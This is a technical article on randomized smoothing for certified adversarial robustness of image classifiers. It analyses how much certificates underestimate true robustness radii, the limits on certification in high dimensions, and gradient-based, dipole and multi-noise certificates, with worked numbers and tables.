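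A region that curves the other way can have an even larger gap. Suppose the losing label occupies a ball centered on the input that contains 20% of the noisy copies, and the winning label occupies everything else. Any shift of the input moves copies out of the ball and raises $p_A$, so the true radius is infinite, but the certificate is again 0.84.

### Cones and wedges under uniform noise

Ettedgui and colleagues prove how large the gap can get for a different kind of noise, spread uniformly over a ball of radius $r$. In their theorem, the losing region is a cone with its tip at the input, and the classifier returns the winning label everywhere outside it. The half-angle θ is measured from the cone's axis to its surface, so a cone with θ near 90 degrees is almost a half-space and one with θ near 0 is a thin spike.

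The best attack of length ε moves the input into the cone along its axis. Ettedgui and colleagues prove this with a reflection argument. If the attacker adds a sideways component, the part of the cone that the noise ball gains is a mirror image of part of what it loses.

Before the attack, the noisy copies fill a ball around the original input. Afterwards they fill a ball of the same size around the shifted input. The two balls overlap, which leaves one crescent that the noise no longer reaches and another that it newly reaches. The measured $p_A$ contains no information about labels outside the original ball. In the worst case, the winning label held the whole lost crescent and has none of the new one, so the certificate can count only the winning points in the overlap. In truth the winning label also has the part of the new crescent that lies outside the cone. With $B_0$ for the original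 ball, $B_\delta$ for the shifted one and $C_\theta$ for the cone, the gap is that part's share of the ball's volume:

$$\nu(\theta) = \frac{\mathrm{Vol}\big(B_\delta \setminus (B_0 \cup C_\theta)\big)}{\mathrm{Vol}(B_0)}.$$

The gap shrinks continuously as the cone widens, and reaches zero at $\theta_m = \arccos(\epsilon/2r)$, where the cone covers the whole new crescent. At θ = 0 the cone has shrunk to a line with no volume. The winning label then has probability 1 both before and after the attack, and the gap is

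$$\nu(0) = 1 - I_{1-(\epsilon/2r)^2}\!\left(\tfrac{d+1}{2},\, \tfrac12\right).$$

Here $I$ is the regularized incomplete beta function. Its value in this case is the overlap's share of the ball, which is also the certificate. The same result holds for a wedge, where two flat pieces of boundary meet at an angle.

For a ball of radius 1 and a shift of 0.1, the values at θ = 0 are as follows.

| Dimension $d$ | True probability after the attack | Certificate | Gap |
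|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 784 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 3,072 | 1 | 0.006 | 0.994 |

As $d$ grows, the certificate tends to 0 and the gap to 1. The overlap has the same volume as the set of points in the original ball that lie more than ε/2 from its centre along the attack direction. In high dimensions hardly any points lie that far out in one direction. Most of the volume is near the surface, but a typical point's distance from the centre is spread over all $d$ directions, with only about $r/\sqrt{d}$ in any one of them. At $d$ = 3,072 that is 0.018, so a point has to be 2.8 standard deviations out to be in that set. Even if every noisy copy gets the same label, the largest shift the method can certify with this noise is about 0.024.

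The gap can also be large for wide cones. At $d$ = 3,072, a cone with a half-angle of 80 degrees leaves the winning label about 99.999% of the shifted ball, but the certificate is still 0.006. This fits the simulations by Ettedgui and colleagues, who drew 200,000 samples for each combination of angle and dimension and found that the gap becomes large for almost every angle. At 85 degrees, however, the true probability after the attack is only about 0.24, so the attack succeeds and a better certificate would correctly fail too.

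The limit as $d$ grows is less general than it looks, because the theorem holds $r$ fixed. The same total noise is then spread over more pixel values, so the noise per value shrinks towards zero. Someone who smooths larger images would normally keep the noise per pixel value at some σ, which means letting $r$ grow as $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. The overlap is then about $2\Phi(-\epsilon/2\sigma)$, which doesn't depend on $d$. For ε = σ = 1, the gap at θ = 0 stays near 0.38 in any high dimension. This gap is still large, but it comes from the shape of the region, whereas the limit of 1 comes partly from the vanishing noise. The Gaussian ball is better evidence that the loss can grow with dimension, because σ stays the same throughout.

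### Testing trained networks

These regions are all invented, and a trained network's boundaries might be flat enough for the certificate to lose very little. Ettedgui and colleagues looked for evidence of a larger loss by enlarging the noise ball and checking whether the winning label's probability rises. For uniform noise with radius $r_1$ and attacks up to size ε, their Proposition 1 shows that the perfect certificate exceeds the probability-only one if the probability does not decrease as the noise radius grows from $r_1$ to $r_1 + \epsilon$.

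The proof starts from the worst region for noise of radius $r_1$, which has no winning points outside the ball of that radius. Enlarging the ball adds only losing points, so the winning probability falls. If it rises instead, the actual region cannot be the worst one.

Ettedgui and colleagues ran the test on three CIFAR-10 models that Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) had trained with uniform noise in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*. They measured each image's class probability at the training radius and at a radius 0.05 larger, and counted the images for which it rose.

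| Noise radius | Share of images with rising probability |
|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.30 | 40.9% |
| 0.50 to 0.55 | 41.9% |
| 0.75 to 0.80 | 41.3% |

Ettedgui and colleagues describe this as nearly half of the correctly classified points, although their formula divides by all the images in the dataset.

Sampling error could account for part of these shares, which are reported without error bars. If an image's true probability falls from 0.900 to 0.895, and each radius is tested with 1,000 noisy copies, the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of about 0.014, so the estimate still rises in roughly a third of trials. With 100,000 copies, it rises about once in 9,000 trials. If enlarging the ball had no effect, the estimate would rise by chance for close to half of the images, ignoring ties. A share of 41% is therefore hard to interpret without the sample size. Repeating the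 test with fresh copies would help, because real rises would recur on the same images.

The scale of the noise also matters. Yang and colleagues match their noise distributions by standard deviation per pixel value. If 0.25 is a standard deviation, the ball's radius is about 13.9. If 0.25 is the radius itself, the noise typically moves each pixel value by only about one brightness step in 255. Almost every noisy copy of an image would then get the same label, and a handful of copies could determine whether the estimate goes up or down.

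The proposition also has a flaw. A region can be the worst case for one particular attack and still include winning points outside the noise ball, because labels outside both the original and the shifted ball affect neither probability. The class only has to win throughout the crescent that the shift removes and lose throughout the crescent that it adds. If the class also wins everywhere outside both balls, its probability can rise with the noise radius even though the certificate is exact. A trained network is very unlikely to have such a contrived region, so a true rise is good evidence of a gap but not proof.

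In another respect, the test is too cautious, because the 59% of images without a rise in winning probability probably have gaps as well. If the winning region ended at the surface of the noise ball, enlarging the radius from 0.25 to 0.30 would divide the winning probability by $1.2^{3072}$, a number with more than 240 digits. A drop from 0.90 to 0.89 is far smaller than that. The test doesn't measure the size of any gap, or how many certified radii would grow if someone closed it.

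### Why certificates weaken as images get larger

Around 2020, several groups proved limits on randomized smoothing in high dimensions, mostly for attacks measured by an ℓp distance with $p$ above 2. The ℓp distance is the $p$-th root of the sum of the absolute pixel changes, each raised to the power $p$. As $p$ grows, it approaches the ℓ∞ distance, the largest change to any single pixel value.

An ℓ∞ attack of size ε can change every pixel value by ε at once, which makes an ℓ2 distance of $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$. For general $p$ above 2, the farthest point in the ℓp ball is $\epsilon\, d^{1/2-1/p}$ away. A Gaussian certificate with ℓ2 radius $R$ therefore covers ℓp attacks up to

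$$R\, d^{1/p - 1/2}.$$

With $R$ = 0.84 and $d$ = 3,072, the ℓ∞ radius is 0.015, or just under 4 of the 255 brightness steps. With the same $R$, the radius for an ImageNet photograph is about half a step.

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might give similarly natural guarantees for general ℓp attacks. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) ruled out a large class of candidates. They proved that if the noise is independent and identically distributed across pixel values, the largest certifiable ℓp radius shrinks at least as fast as $d^{1/p-1/2}$, the rate that Gaussian noise already achieves.

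Yang and colleagues removed the assumption about the noise. Their theorem covers any smoothing scheme, even one that uses a different distribution at every input. Such a theorem needs some requirement of usefulness, because extremely wide noise makes the smoothed classifier constant, which is perfectly robust and worthless. They ask for two things:

- **Robustness.** If any base classifier gives a label probability at least $1/2 + s$ at one input, the label keeps at least 1/2 at every input within distance ε.
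- **Accuracy.** For any two inputs at least 1 apart, some base classifier gives a label probabilities that differ by at least $\ell$ between them.

If $s/\ell$ is below a certain constant, they prove that

$$\epsilon \le K\,(s/\ell)^{1/4}\, /\, C_2,$$

where $K$ is another constant and $C_2$ depends on how one measures distance between inputs. For ℓp distances this makes ε at most of order $\min(1, d^{1/p-1/2})$. The ℓ∞ radius has to shrink as $1/\sqrt{d}$, and even the ℓ1 and ℓ2 radii cannot grow with the number of pixels.

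The constant $C_2$ comes from a property of normed spaces called cotype, which concerns sums of vectors with random signs. Suppose $d$ vectors each change a different pixel value by 1, and we add them with random plus or minus signs. The sum has length $\sqrt{d}$ in ℓ2 but only 1 in ℓ∞, because no pixel value changes by more than 1. Smoothing assigns a noise distribution to every input, and the natural distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any one region. Under that distance, random sums must grow about as fast as in ℓ2, so no assignment can reproduce ℓ∞ distances without distorting them by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$. This distortion ruins robustness if some close inputs get very different distributions, or accuracy if some distant inputs get nearly identical ones.

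The choice of noise can still matter a lot at a fixed dimension. For ℓ1 attacks of size 2 on ImageNet, Yang and colleagues certified 42% of images with uniform noise over a cube, compared with 26% for the earlier method based on Laplace noise. Against ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, the other spherically symmetric distributions they tried did about as well as Gaussian noise but no better.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, turned the question round and asked how much noise a given ℓp guarantee requires. They suppose that a noise distribution protects every base classifier against attacks of size ε, whenever the winning label leads the runner-up by more than Δ in probability. Shifting such a distribution by any allowed attack can change the probability of any region by at most Δ. Otherwise, someone could build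 a base classifier out of the region that changes more. In one dimension this already forces the noise to be wide. Blum and colleagues then find at least $d/2$ perpendicular attack directions, each with ℓ2 length $\epsilon\, d^{1/2-1/p}$, and add up the noise required along each. The average squared length of the noise $\eta$ must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\eta\|_2^2 \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon^2 d^{\,2-2/p}}{800}\cdot\frac{1-\Delta}{\Delta^2}.$$

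If the attacker can change every pixel value by 8 steps out of 255 and Δ is 0.5, the theorem requires noise of at least 22 steps per pixel value for a CIFAR-10 image and 155 for an ImageNet image. Gaussian noise with the usual certificate would need to be about 30 times as large, because the theorem's bound grows at the right rate but has a loose constant.

From this, Blum and colleagues argue that the noise must eventually overwhelm the image and make the smoothed classifier trivial. This step is weaker than the theorem because, as Cohen and colleagues argue, a high-resolution image can also tolerate more noise per pixel. If the extra pixels mostly repeat the detail of a smaller image, averaging neighbouring pixels roughly offsets the extra noise the theorem requires, so the added resolution doesn't make the problem worse. The problem may already be serious for the smaller image, though.

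*Extensions and limitations of randomized smoothing for robustness guarantees* (Hayes, 2020) reaches the same rate for a family called generalized Gaussian noise, but its result is weaker. Hayes bounds the effect of an attack using the probabilities of the top two labels and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. His certified radius shrinks with $d$ for $p$ above 2, but this could be due to a weakness in the proof. With Gaussian noise at σ = 1 and probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence method certifies an ℓ2 radius of 0.67, while the Neyman–Pearson lemma gives 0.84.

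### Limits on the certificate and limits on the classifier

Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues (2021), in *Completing the Picture*, extended the results to ℓ2 attacks for any noise distribution that is continuous and symmetric about the origin. Their limit on the certified radius is

$$R < \frac{5}{\sqrt{d}}\,\Psi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{p_A}{1 - 5\times 10^{-7}}\right),$$

where $\Psi^{-1}(u)$ is the radius of the centred ball that contains a share $u$ of the noise. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) describes this limit as diminishing as $d$ grows. That is true if the total amount of noise stays fixed. For uniform noise in a ball of radius 1 at $d$ = 3,072, the limit is 0.09, so no probability-only certificate could have covered the shift of 0.1 in the cone example. For Gaussian noise with a fixed σ, however, the ball that holds most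 of the noise has a radius of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. The two square roots cancel, and the limit is about 5σ in any high dimension.

With σ = 1, $p_A$ = 0.8 and $d$ = 3,072, the limit is 5.05, but the ball-shaped region with these values has a true radius of 8.15. The true radius can exceed the limit because the limit applies only to what can be proved from $p_A$. To prove the limit, Wu and colleagues construct a base classifier with the same class probability, and a shift that brings the probability of its winning label below 1/2. Any certified radius that holds for every classifier with that $p_A$ must then be smaller than the length of the shift. Wu and colleagues also found that certified radii on real data come close to their upper bounds, so little more can be gained from $p_A$ alone.

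The certified ℓp radii shrink because of a similar requirement. Kumar and colleagues take the worst case over all classifiers with the measured probabilities, and Yang and colleagues' robustness condition applies to any base classifier. For the ball-shaped region at $d$ = 3,072, the true ℓ∞ radius is about 37 brightness steps, compared with the certified 4. The true radius also shrinks as images get larger, but only as $d^{-1/4}$. Yang and colleagues limit their conclusion to methods that use only the class probability. They suggest that using more information about the base classifier could avoid the limitation, as could smoothing schemes designed for more than two classes, since they proved the theorem for two. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) follows the first suggestion by using one additional noise distribution and, under a condition on the decision region, proves a certified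 radius that grows as $\sqrt{d}$.

Blum and colleagues' noise requirement also depends on protecting every base classifier. A certificate fitted to one network could let an engineer prove the same radius with less noise if that network's region is favourable.

Some limits do apply to the smoothed classifier itself. If the noisy versions of two inputs have almost the same distribution, every base classifier gives the inputs almost the same label probabilities, and knowing more about the decision region cannot separate them. The slope limit on $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ quantifies this for Gaussian noise. If two images from different classes are a distance of 1 apart, their correct labels cannot both have a probability above 0.69 when σ = 1, but both can reach 0.977 when σ = 0.25.

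In *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) study this loss of accuracy for noise in general. They show that at some noise levels, smoothing cannot produce certain classifiers from any base classifier. If the most accurate classifier for a task is one of these, smoothing lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and even a perfect certificate would not restore it.

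## Adding the gradient of the smoothed classifier

The model runs used to estimate $p_A$ also give the positions of the noisy copies classified as $A$. A certificate based only on probabilities doesn't use these positions. Their simplest summary is the gradient of $p_A$, whose norm (length) is the rate at which $p_A$ rises in the steepest direction.

Two groups independently derived the largest radius that $p_A$ and its gradient can certify together. Levine and colleagues call their certificate "second-order" because it limits how quickly the slope of $p_A$ can change. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, use the term "first-order information" because the gradient is a first derivative. The two certificates are the same for ℓ2 attacks.

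### Estimating the gradient from labels

A classifier that returns only labels has no useful gradient of its own, since its output is constant within each decision region and jumps at the boundary. The probability $p_A$ does vary smoothly, and the slope formula behind the Lipschitz bound gives its gradient:

$$\nabla p_A(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon\, h(x+\varepsilon)\big],$$

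where $h$ is 1 if the noisy copy gets the winning label and 0 otherwise. To estimate the gradient, one adds up the noise vectors of the winning copies, divides by the total number of copies, and divides by $\sigma^2$.

In the half-space with $p_A$ = 0.8 and σ = 1, the winning copies all lie on the input's side of the boundary, so their noise vectors don't cancel. The average has length 0.28 and points directly away from the boundary. For a slab or ball centered on the input, every winning copy has a winning mirror image on the opposite side of the input, so the noise vectors cancel and the gradient is zero.

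Averaging the network's backpropagated gradients is not a safe alternative. Levine and colleagues give the example of a score whose slope in some direction is $2N$ at one in every $2N$ noisy copies and zero at the rest. The average slope is 1, but about 61% of the time a sample of $N$ copies includes none of the steep copies and gives an estimate of zero. Ruling this out would require a known, small Lipschitz constant for the network, and randomized smoothing is useful largely because it doesn't need one.

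### Why the worst region is a slab

The gradient determines the average position, along the attack direction, of the noisy copies classified as the top class. A half-space puts these copies as far from the attack as possible, which gives the largest gradient that $p_A$ allows. If the measured gradient is smaller, the true region can't be that half-space, and the worst case must include some copies classified as another class on the side of the input away from the attack.

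The generalized Neyman–Pearson lemma shows where they go. Let $s$ again be the position along the attack direction, and let $\rho$ be the length of the attack. With conditions on both $p_A$ and the average of $s$, the worst region consists of the points where

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{2s\rho - \rho^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) \le k_1 + k_2 s.$$

The left side is an exponential curve in $s$ and the right side is a straight line. A line can lie above an exponential curve on only one interval, so the region is a slab between two parallel planes perpendicular to the attack. Without the gradient condition, $k_2$ is zero, the line is flat, and the region is the usual half-space.

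Suppose the slab extends $a\sigma$ in front of the input, towards the attack, and $b\sigma$ behind it. The two measurements determine $a$ and $b$:

$$\Phi(a) - \Phi(-b) = p_A, \qquad \phi(a) - \phi(b) = \sigma\,\|\nabla p_A(x)\|.$$

After an attack of length $\rho$, the winning label's probability is then at least

$$\Phi\!\left(a - \frac{\rho}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\!\left(-b - \frac{\rho}{\sigma}\right),$$

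and the certified radius is the $\rho$ at which this falls to 1/2. Levine and colleagues write the same result with a single unknown, $a' = \Phi(-b)$, the probability of the losing copies behind the input. Mohapatra and colleagues print the gradient equation with its sign reversed, which would give a radius of −0.84 for the half-space above. The line before it in their proof has the correct sign.

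The worst attack goes directly against the gradient, and only the gradient's norm affects the ℓ2 radius. The largest norm that $p_A$ allows is $\phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A))/\sigma$. At that norm, the back plane moves to infinity, so the slab becomes a half-space and the radius returns to $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. For $p_A$ = 0.8 and σ = 1, the radius grows as the gradient's norm shrinks.

| Gradient norm, as a share of the maximum | Certified radius |
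|---|---|
| 100% | 0.84 |
| 75% | 0.92 |
| 50% | 1.01 |
| 25% | 1.13 |
| 0% | 1.27 |

The bound also limits how sharply any smoothed classifier can curve. The Lipschitz limit on $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ alone would allow $p_A$ to be flat at the input and then immediately fall at the maximum rate, from 0.8 to 0.71 within a distance of 0.3. If the gradient is zero at the input, however, the slab bound keeps $p_A$ at 0.78 or above over that distance. Levine and colleagues conclude from this limit on curvature that smoothing cannot approximate every Lipschitz function.

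### The most that the gradient can add

The slab and the ball from the three-region example both have $p_A$ = 0.8 and a gradient of zero, so using the gradient raises the certified radius of both from 0.84 to 1.27. This is the true radius for the slab. For the ball in 3,072 dimensions, the true radius is 8.15, so the increase is only about 6% of the difference between the original certified radius and the true one.

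A zero gradient only requires the losing copies to balance. Two opposite directions are enough for this, though the copies could also be spread over thousands of directions, as they are around the ball. The worst case therefore puts half of the losing copies in front of the input and half behind, and the attacker moves towards one of the halves. The certificate is close to what $p_A$ alone would give if there were half as many losing copies. The next table shows the certificate for a zero gradient, which is the best case, for several class probabilities at σ = 1.

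| $p_A$ | Radius from $p_A$ alone | Radius if the gradient is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 1.27 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 1.64 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 2.58 |
| 0.999 | 3.09 | 3.29 |

The gain is at most about 0.46σ, which is a small share of the radius when $p_A$ is high. The slab is a real base classifier with the measured values, so no proof can certify a larger radius from $p_A$ and the gradient alone. Levine and colleagues therefore present their certificate as a negative result that should guide, or limit, further work on derivatives.

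They illustrate it on the Swiss roll, a two-dimensional dataset in which two classes wind around each other. With 100 million noisy copies per point, most radii barely grew, largely because the ordinary certificates of the two classes already nearly touched along much of the boundary. Radii grew visibly only at points near the middle of a class with the other class on several sides, where $p_A$ is near a peak and its gradient is small.

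### Bounding the norm

A smaller gradient gives a larger radius, so underestimating the gradient's norm could certify a radius that is too large. The certificate therefore needs an upper bound on the norm. Levine and colleagues write in their discussion of estimation that a lower bound is sufficient, but this is a slip. Their next theorem limits how far the true value can exceed the estimate, which gives an upper bound.

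According to Mohapatra and colleagues, estimating the whole gradient vector takes 10 billion samples for a CIFAR-10 image and nearly a trillion for an ImageNet photograph, since the number grows in proportion to the dimension $d$. They don't state what accuracy these figures are for, but it seems to be high. At σ = 1, averaging 10 billion noise vectors for a CIFAR-10 image leaves a typical error of less than 0.001, while the gradient at $p_A$ = 0.8 can be as long as 0.28.

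The ℓ2 certificate needs only the norm, and there are cheaper ways to bound that. Levine and colleagues draw noise vectors in independent pairs, $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon'$, and use

$$\|\nabla p_A(x)\|^2 = \frac{1}{\sigma^4}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\varepsilon\cdot\varepsilon')\,h(x+\varepsilon)\,h(x+\varepsilon')\big].$$

If both copies get the winning label, the pair contributes the dot product of its noise vectors, and otherwise it contributes zero. When the winning copies tend to lie on the same side of the input, the dot products are positive on average. With $n$ pairs and error rate $\eta$, the upper bound on this average adds a margin of

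$$4\sigma^2\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}\ln\frac{1}{\eta}}.$$

For a CIFAR-10 image and 100,000 model runs, this margin alone allows a norm of about 1.65/σ, six times the largest value possible at $p_A$ = 0.8. Even if the estimate is exactly zero, it takes about 120 million runs before the bound rules anything out. (Both figures give half of a 0.1% error rate to the gradient and leave the other half for $p_A$.)

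Levine and colleagues therefore tested the certificate on images of handwritten digits reduced to 7 by 7 pixels. Even with only 49 dimensions, they saw no significant increases in the radius until they used 10 million runs per image. With fewer runs, the radius can be smaller than the ordinary one, because splitting the error rate reduces it more than a loose gradient bound increases it.

Mohapatra and colleagues get a much more precise estimate from the same number of runs by dividing the runs into two halves, averaging the noise vectors in each half, and taking the dot product of the two averages. This compares every copy in one half with every copy in the other, so 200,000 runs give 10 billion comparisons instead of 100,000. They also weight winning copies by +1/2 and losing ones by −1/2, which reduces the random error without changing the expected value. The number of runs needed now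 grows only with $\sqrt{d}$, so an ImageNet photograph, which has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, needs about 7 times as many runs.

With 200,000 runs at σ = 1, their formula gives an upper bound of 0.042 on the gradient's norm when the dot product of the averages is zero. At $p_A$ = 0.8, that would certify a radius of about 1.18, not far below the ideal 1.27. But at $p_A$ = 0.99 the norm can't exceed 0.027 anyway, so the bound adds nothing. At this sample size, the same is true whenever $p_A$ is above about 0.98.

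### Results for ordinary ℓ2 attacks

Mohapatra and colleagues certified the networks that Cohen and colleagues had trained, using 200,000 runs per CIFAR-10 image and 1,250,000 per ImageNet photograph. Certified accuracy against ℓ2 attacks improved only marginally, mostly at small radii. For ℓ1 attacks on ImageNet, they also used their observed averages to calculate the certificates that larger samples, of up to 6.4 million runs, would give. In that calculation, the gains extended to larger radii but not to the largest ones. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* compared Mohapatra and colleagues' published ℓ2 curves with its own results and also judged their improvements small, especially on ImageNet.

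The experiment can't establish that existing certificates are already near-optimal, which is how Mohapatra and colleagues explain the small ℓ2 gains. A ball-shaped region with $p_A$ = 0.99 would show no gain at these sample sizes, even though its true radius is far larger than its certified radius. Nearly flat boundaries in trained networks would produce small gains, but so would a high $p_A$ on most images, or losing regions that lie in many directions the gradient can't distinguish.

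Gradient certificates seem to have had little influence on practice since. The survey *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) discusses the two 2020 papers under local information and suggests combining their approach with other improvements. In November 2026, Zargarbashi and colleagues still computed their Gaussian certificates from the half-space bound alone.

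### Attacks that cannot go against the gradient

The gradient is more useful when the attacker's choice of direction is limited. Mohapatra and colleagues show that adding the gradient changes the certified region from a ball to a shape that extends farthest along the gradient, the direction in which $p_A$ increases, and least far in the opposite direction. The region remains convex.

The half-space has the largest gradient that $p_A$ allows, and no other region has both the same $p_A$ and the same gradient. Exact measurements of both would leave the half-space as the only candidate, so the certificate would cover all of it. The ℓ2 radius would still be 0.84, because that is the distance to the boundary.

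Suppose the direction towards this boundary involves all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image equally. An attacker who changes only the red values, a third of the total, needs an ℓ2 change of 0.84 × √3 = 1.46 to reach the boundary. An ℓ1 attack, which is limited by the sum of the absolute changes, needs a total change of 0.84 × √3,072 = 46.6, whereas the probability-only certificate guarantees only 0.84.

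By convexity, an ℓ1 certificate only has to check changes to a single pixel value, because every other attack of the same size is a mixture of those. The worst such change goes against the gradient's largest component, so the certificate needs an upper bound on that component. It also needs a lower bound on the gradient's overall norm, because a large gradient in the other directions improves the certificate. In the ℓ2 case, the norm needs an upper bound instead.

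In the experiments, certified accuracy rose much more for ℓ1 attacks and for ℓ2 attacks on the red channel than for general ℓ2 attacks. The ℓ1 results were still below the best from uniform noise, but Mohapatra and colleagues argue that their method gives the best combined protection because uniform noise does poorly against ℓ2 attacks.

Adding the gradient helped less against ℓ∞ attacks. If the gradient is spread evenly over the pixels, such an attack can move in exactly the opposite direction. The certificate also needs the sum of the absolute gradient components, and the number of runs needed to estimate it grows in proportion to $d$. With 4 million runs per CIFAR-10 image, the improvement was small.

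### Testing opposite pairs

Levine and colleagues also developed a method whose sampling cost doesn't depend on the number of pixels. In Gaussian dipole smoothing, each time they test $x+\varepsilon$ they also test its mirror image $x-\varepsilon$. They then estimate two probabilities:

$$C^S = \Pr(\text{both copies win}), \qquad C^N = \Pr(x+\varepsilon \text{ wins and } x-\varepsilon \text{ loses}).$$

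Together they add up to $p_A$. The extra information is how often both copies lose. If two opposite copies both lose, an attack can move towards only one of them. The bound after an attack of length $\rho$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(C^N)-\tfrac{\rho}{\sigma}\right) + \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\tfrac{1+C^S}{2}\right)-\tfrac{\rho}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\tfrac{1-C^S}{2}\right)-\tfrac{\rho}{\sigma}\right).$$

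In the worst region, the copies that win in pairs fill a slab centered on the input, and this slab accounts for the last two terms. The copies that win alone fill a half-space behind the slab.

For the half-space with $p_A$ = 0.8, two opposite copies never both lose, and the radius stays at 0.84. For the slab and the ball, opposite copies always get the same result, and the radius is 1.27, the same as with a zero gradient. The method is weaker for less regular regions. If the losing copies are scattered so finely that a copy's result is independent of its mirror image's, both copies lose in 4% of pairs and the radius is only 0.90. The gradient would then be close to zero, so the gradient certificate would be close to 1.27 if measuring the gradient exactly were practical.

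Dipole smoothing also has a drawback, because each pair of runs supplies only one independent sample and the error rate has to cover two estimates. At σ = 0.25, Levine and colleagues found modest improvements on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, particularly with a million runs per image, though the million-run tests used only 100 images from each dataset. Most of the improvement was on images with small radii. When every noisy copy of an image received the winning label, its radius fell, typically by less than 1%.

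In one ImageNet test, with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 runs, dipole smoothing seemed to do worse than the ordinary method. Levine and colleagues traced this to rounding. Their code stored radii to three significant figures, so for images whose noisy copies were all classified the same way, it compared 1.89 with 1.91 and exaggerated the difference.

### All the derivatives at once

Second and higher derivatives contain information that the gradient lacks. The slab and the ball have the same $p_A$ and the same gradient, but their second derivatives differ. At σ = 1, the second derivative of $p_A$ for the slab is −0.45 in the direction across it and zero in the others. For the ball, it is about −0.007 in all 3,072 directions.

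Mohapatra and colleagues prove that with Gaussian noise, the complete set of derivatives at one input determines $p_A$ everywhere. A Taylor series reconstructs a function from its derivatives at one point. For many functions it works only near that point, but for a Gaussian-smoothed classifier it converges at every distance. If every derivative were known exactly, only one smoothed classifier would be possible, and the underestimation gap would be zero. Mohapatra and colleagues point out that the limits proved for high-dimensional images therefore cannot apply to every certificate that uses derivatives.

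The theorem doesn't lead to a practical method because it requires infinitely many exact derivatives and doesn't establish how many would be enough for a given accuracy. One can estimate each derivative from labels by weighting the copies with a polynomial in the noise instead of the noise vector, but the number of derivatives grows very quickly with their order. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 first derivatives, 4.7 million distinct second derivatives and 4.8 billion third derivatives. Each one also adds a condition to the search for the worst region, and *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* calls the full problem intractable. Ettedgui and colleagues consider even first derivatives extremely demanding to compute, which is true of the full gradient but less so of its norm.

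A certificate could instead use a few summaries, such as the sum of the second derivatives over all directions. Multiplying this sum by σ gives the rate at which $p_A$ changes as the noise gets wider, so measuring $p_A$ at two slightly different noise levels is enough to estimate it. At σ = 1, the rate is −0.45 for the slab and about −22 for the ball.

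## Probing the decision region with many noise distributions

As the noise gets wider, $p_A$ falls about 50 times faster for the ball than for the slab, so a second noise level is enough to distinguish them. Ettedgui and colleagues generalize this by keeping one smoothing noise $q_0$ for predictions and adding any number of information noises to learn about the decision region.

### Why information noise costs no accuracy

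The ordinary certificate uses the same noise distribution for prediction and certification. Wider noise reaches more of the decision region but usually makes the smoothed classifier less accurate. With separate distributions, an engineer can keep σ = 0.5 for predictions and run the base classifier on copies of the input with σ = 1 noise during certification. These extra runs don't affect predictions, so accuracy stays the same. The method still works on any model because it only needs a label from each run.

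The base classifier may do badly on copies noisier than the ones it saw in training. In that case the measurement is still valid, but it may not improve the certificate much.

### A second noise level in the running example

The half-space, the slab and the ball in 3,072 dimensions all have $p_A$ = 0.8 at σ = 1, and the slab and the ball both have a gradient of zero. Their class probabilities differ at σ = 0.9, where the half-space has $\Phi(0.84/0.9)$ = 0.825, the slab has $2\Phi(1.28/0.9) - 1$ = 0.845, and the ball has almost 1. The ball's probability rises this much because the average squared distance of the noisy copies from the input falls from 3,072 to 2,488. The ball's squared radius is 3,138, about ten standard deviations above the new average, so almost every copy is inside.

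Under centred, spherically symmetric noise, the probability of the winning label depends only on what share of each sphere around the input gets that label, not on where those points lie. This limits how much adding more such noises can improve the certificate. In the slab, the losing points on each sphere form two caps on opposite sides. If we merge them into one cap of the same total area, the probability stays the same for noise of any width, but the new region is almost a half-space with its boundary 0.84 from the input. The certificate must also hold for that region, so the slab's certified radius stays at about 0.84 however many such noises we use.

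For the ball, by contrast, exact measurements at both noise levels would certify its full radius, because no other region fits both. The ratio of the narrower Gaussian's density to the original's falls with distance from the input. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the centred ball therefore has the highest class probability at σ = 0.9 of any region with $p_A$ = 0.8 at σ = 1.

| Winning region | Class probability at σ = 0.9 | True radius | Certified from $p_A$ and the gradient | Certified from all centred Gaussian noises |
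|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-space | 0.825 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Slab | 0.845 | 1.27 | 1.27 | 0.84 |
| Ball, $d$ = 3,072 | almost 1 | 8.15 | 1.27 | 8.15 |

The last column assumes exact probabilities. If they are estimated by sampling, σ = 0.9 is a poor choice for the large ball, because the two noise distributions hardly overlap in 3,072 dimensions. Copies made with σ = 0.9 lie about 50 from the input and copies made with σ = 1 about 55, each give or take 0.7. Suppose the winning region is a ball of radius 53 plus everything on the near side of a flat boundary 0.84 away. At σ = 0.9, only about one copy in ten million gets another label, so 100,000 runs would almost certainly fail to distinguish this region from the large ball. At σ = 1, nearly all the copies lie outside the smaller ball, and the true radius is 0.84.

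A noise level of 0.99 works better. The two sets of copies overlap heavily, and the class probability is 0.95 for the large ball but 0.80 for both the half-space and the combined region. Telling three known shapes apart is much easier than ruling out every shape that would give a smaller radius.

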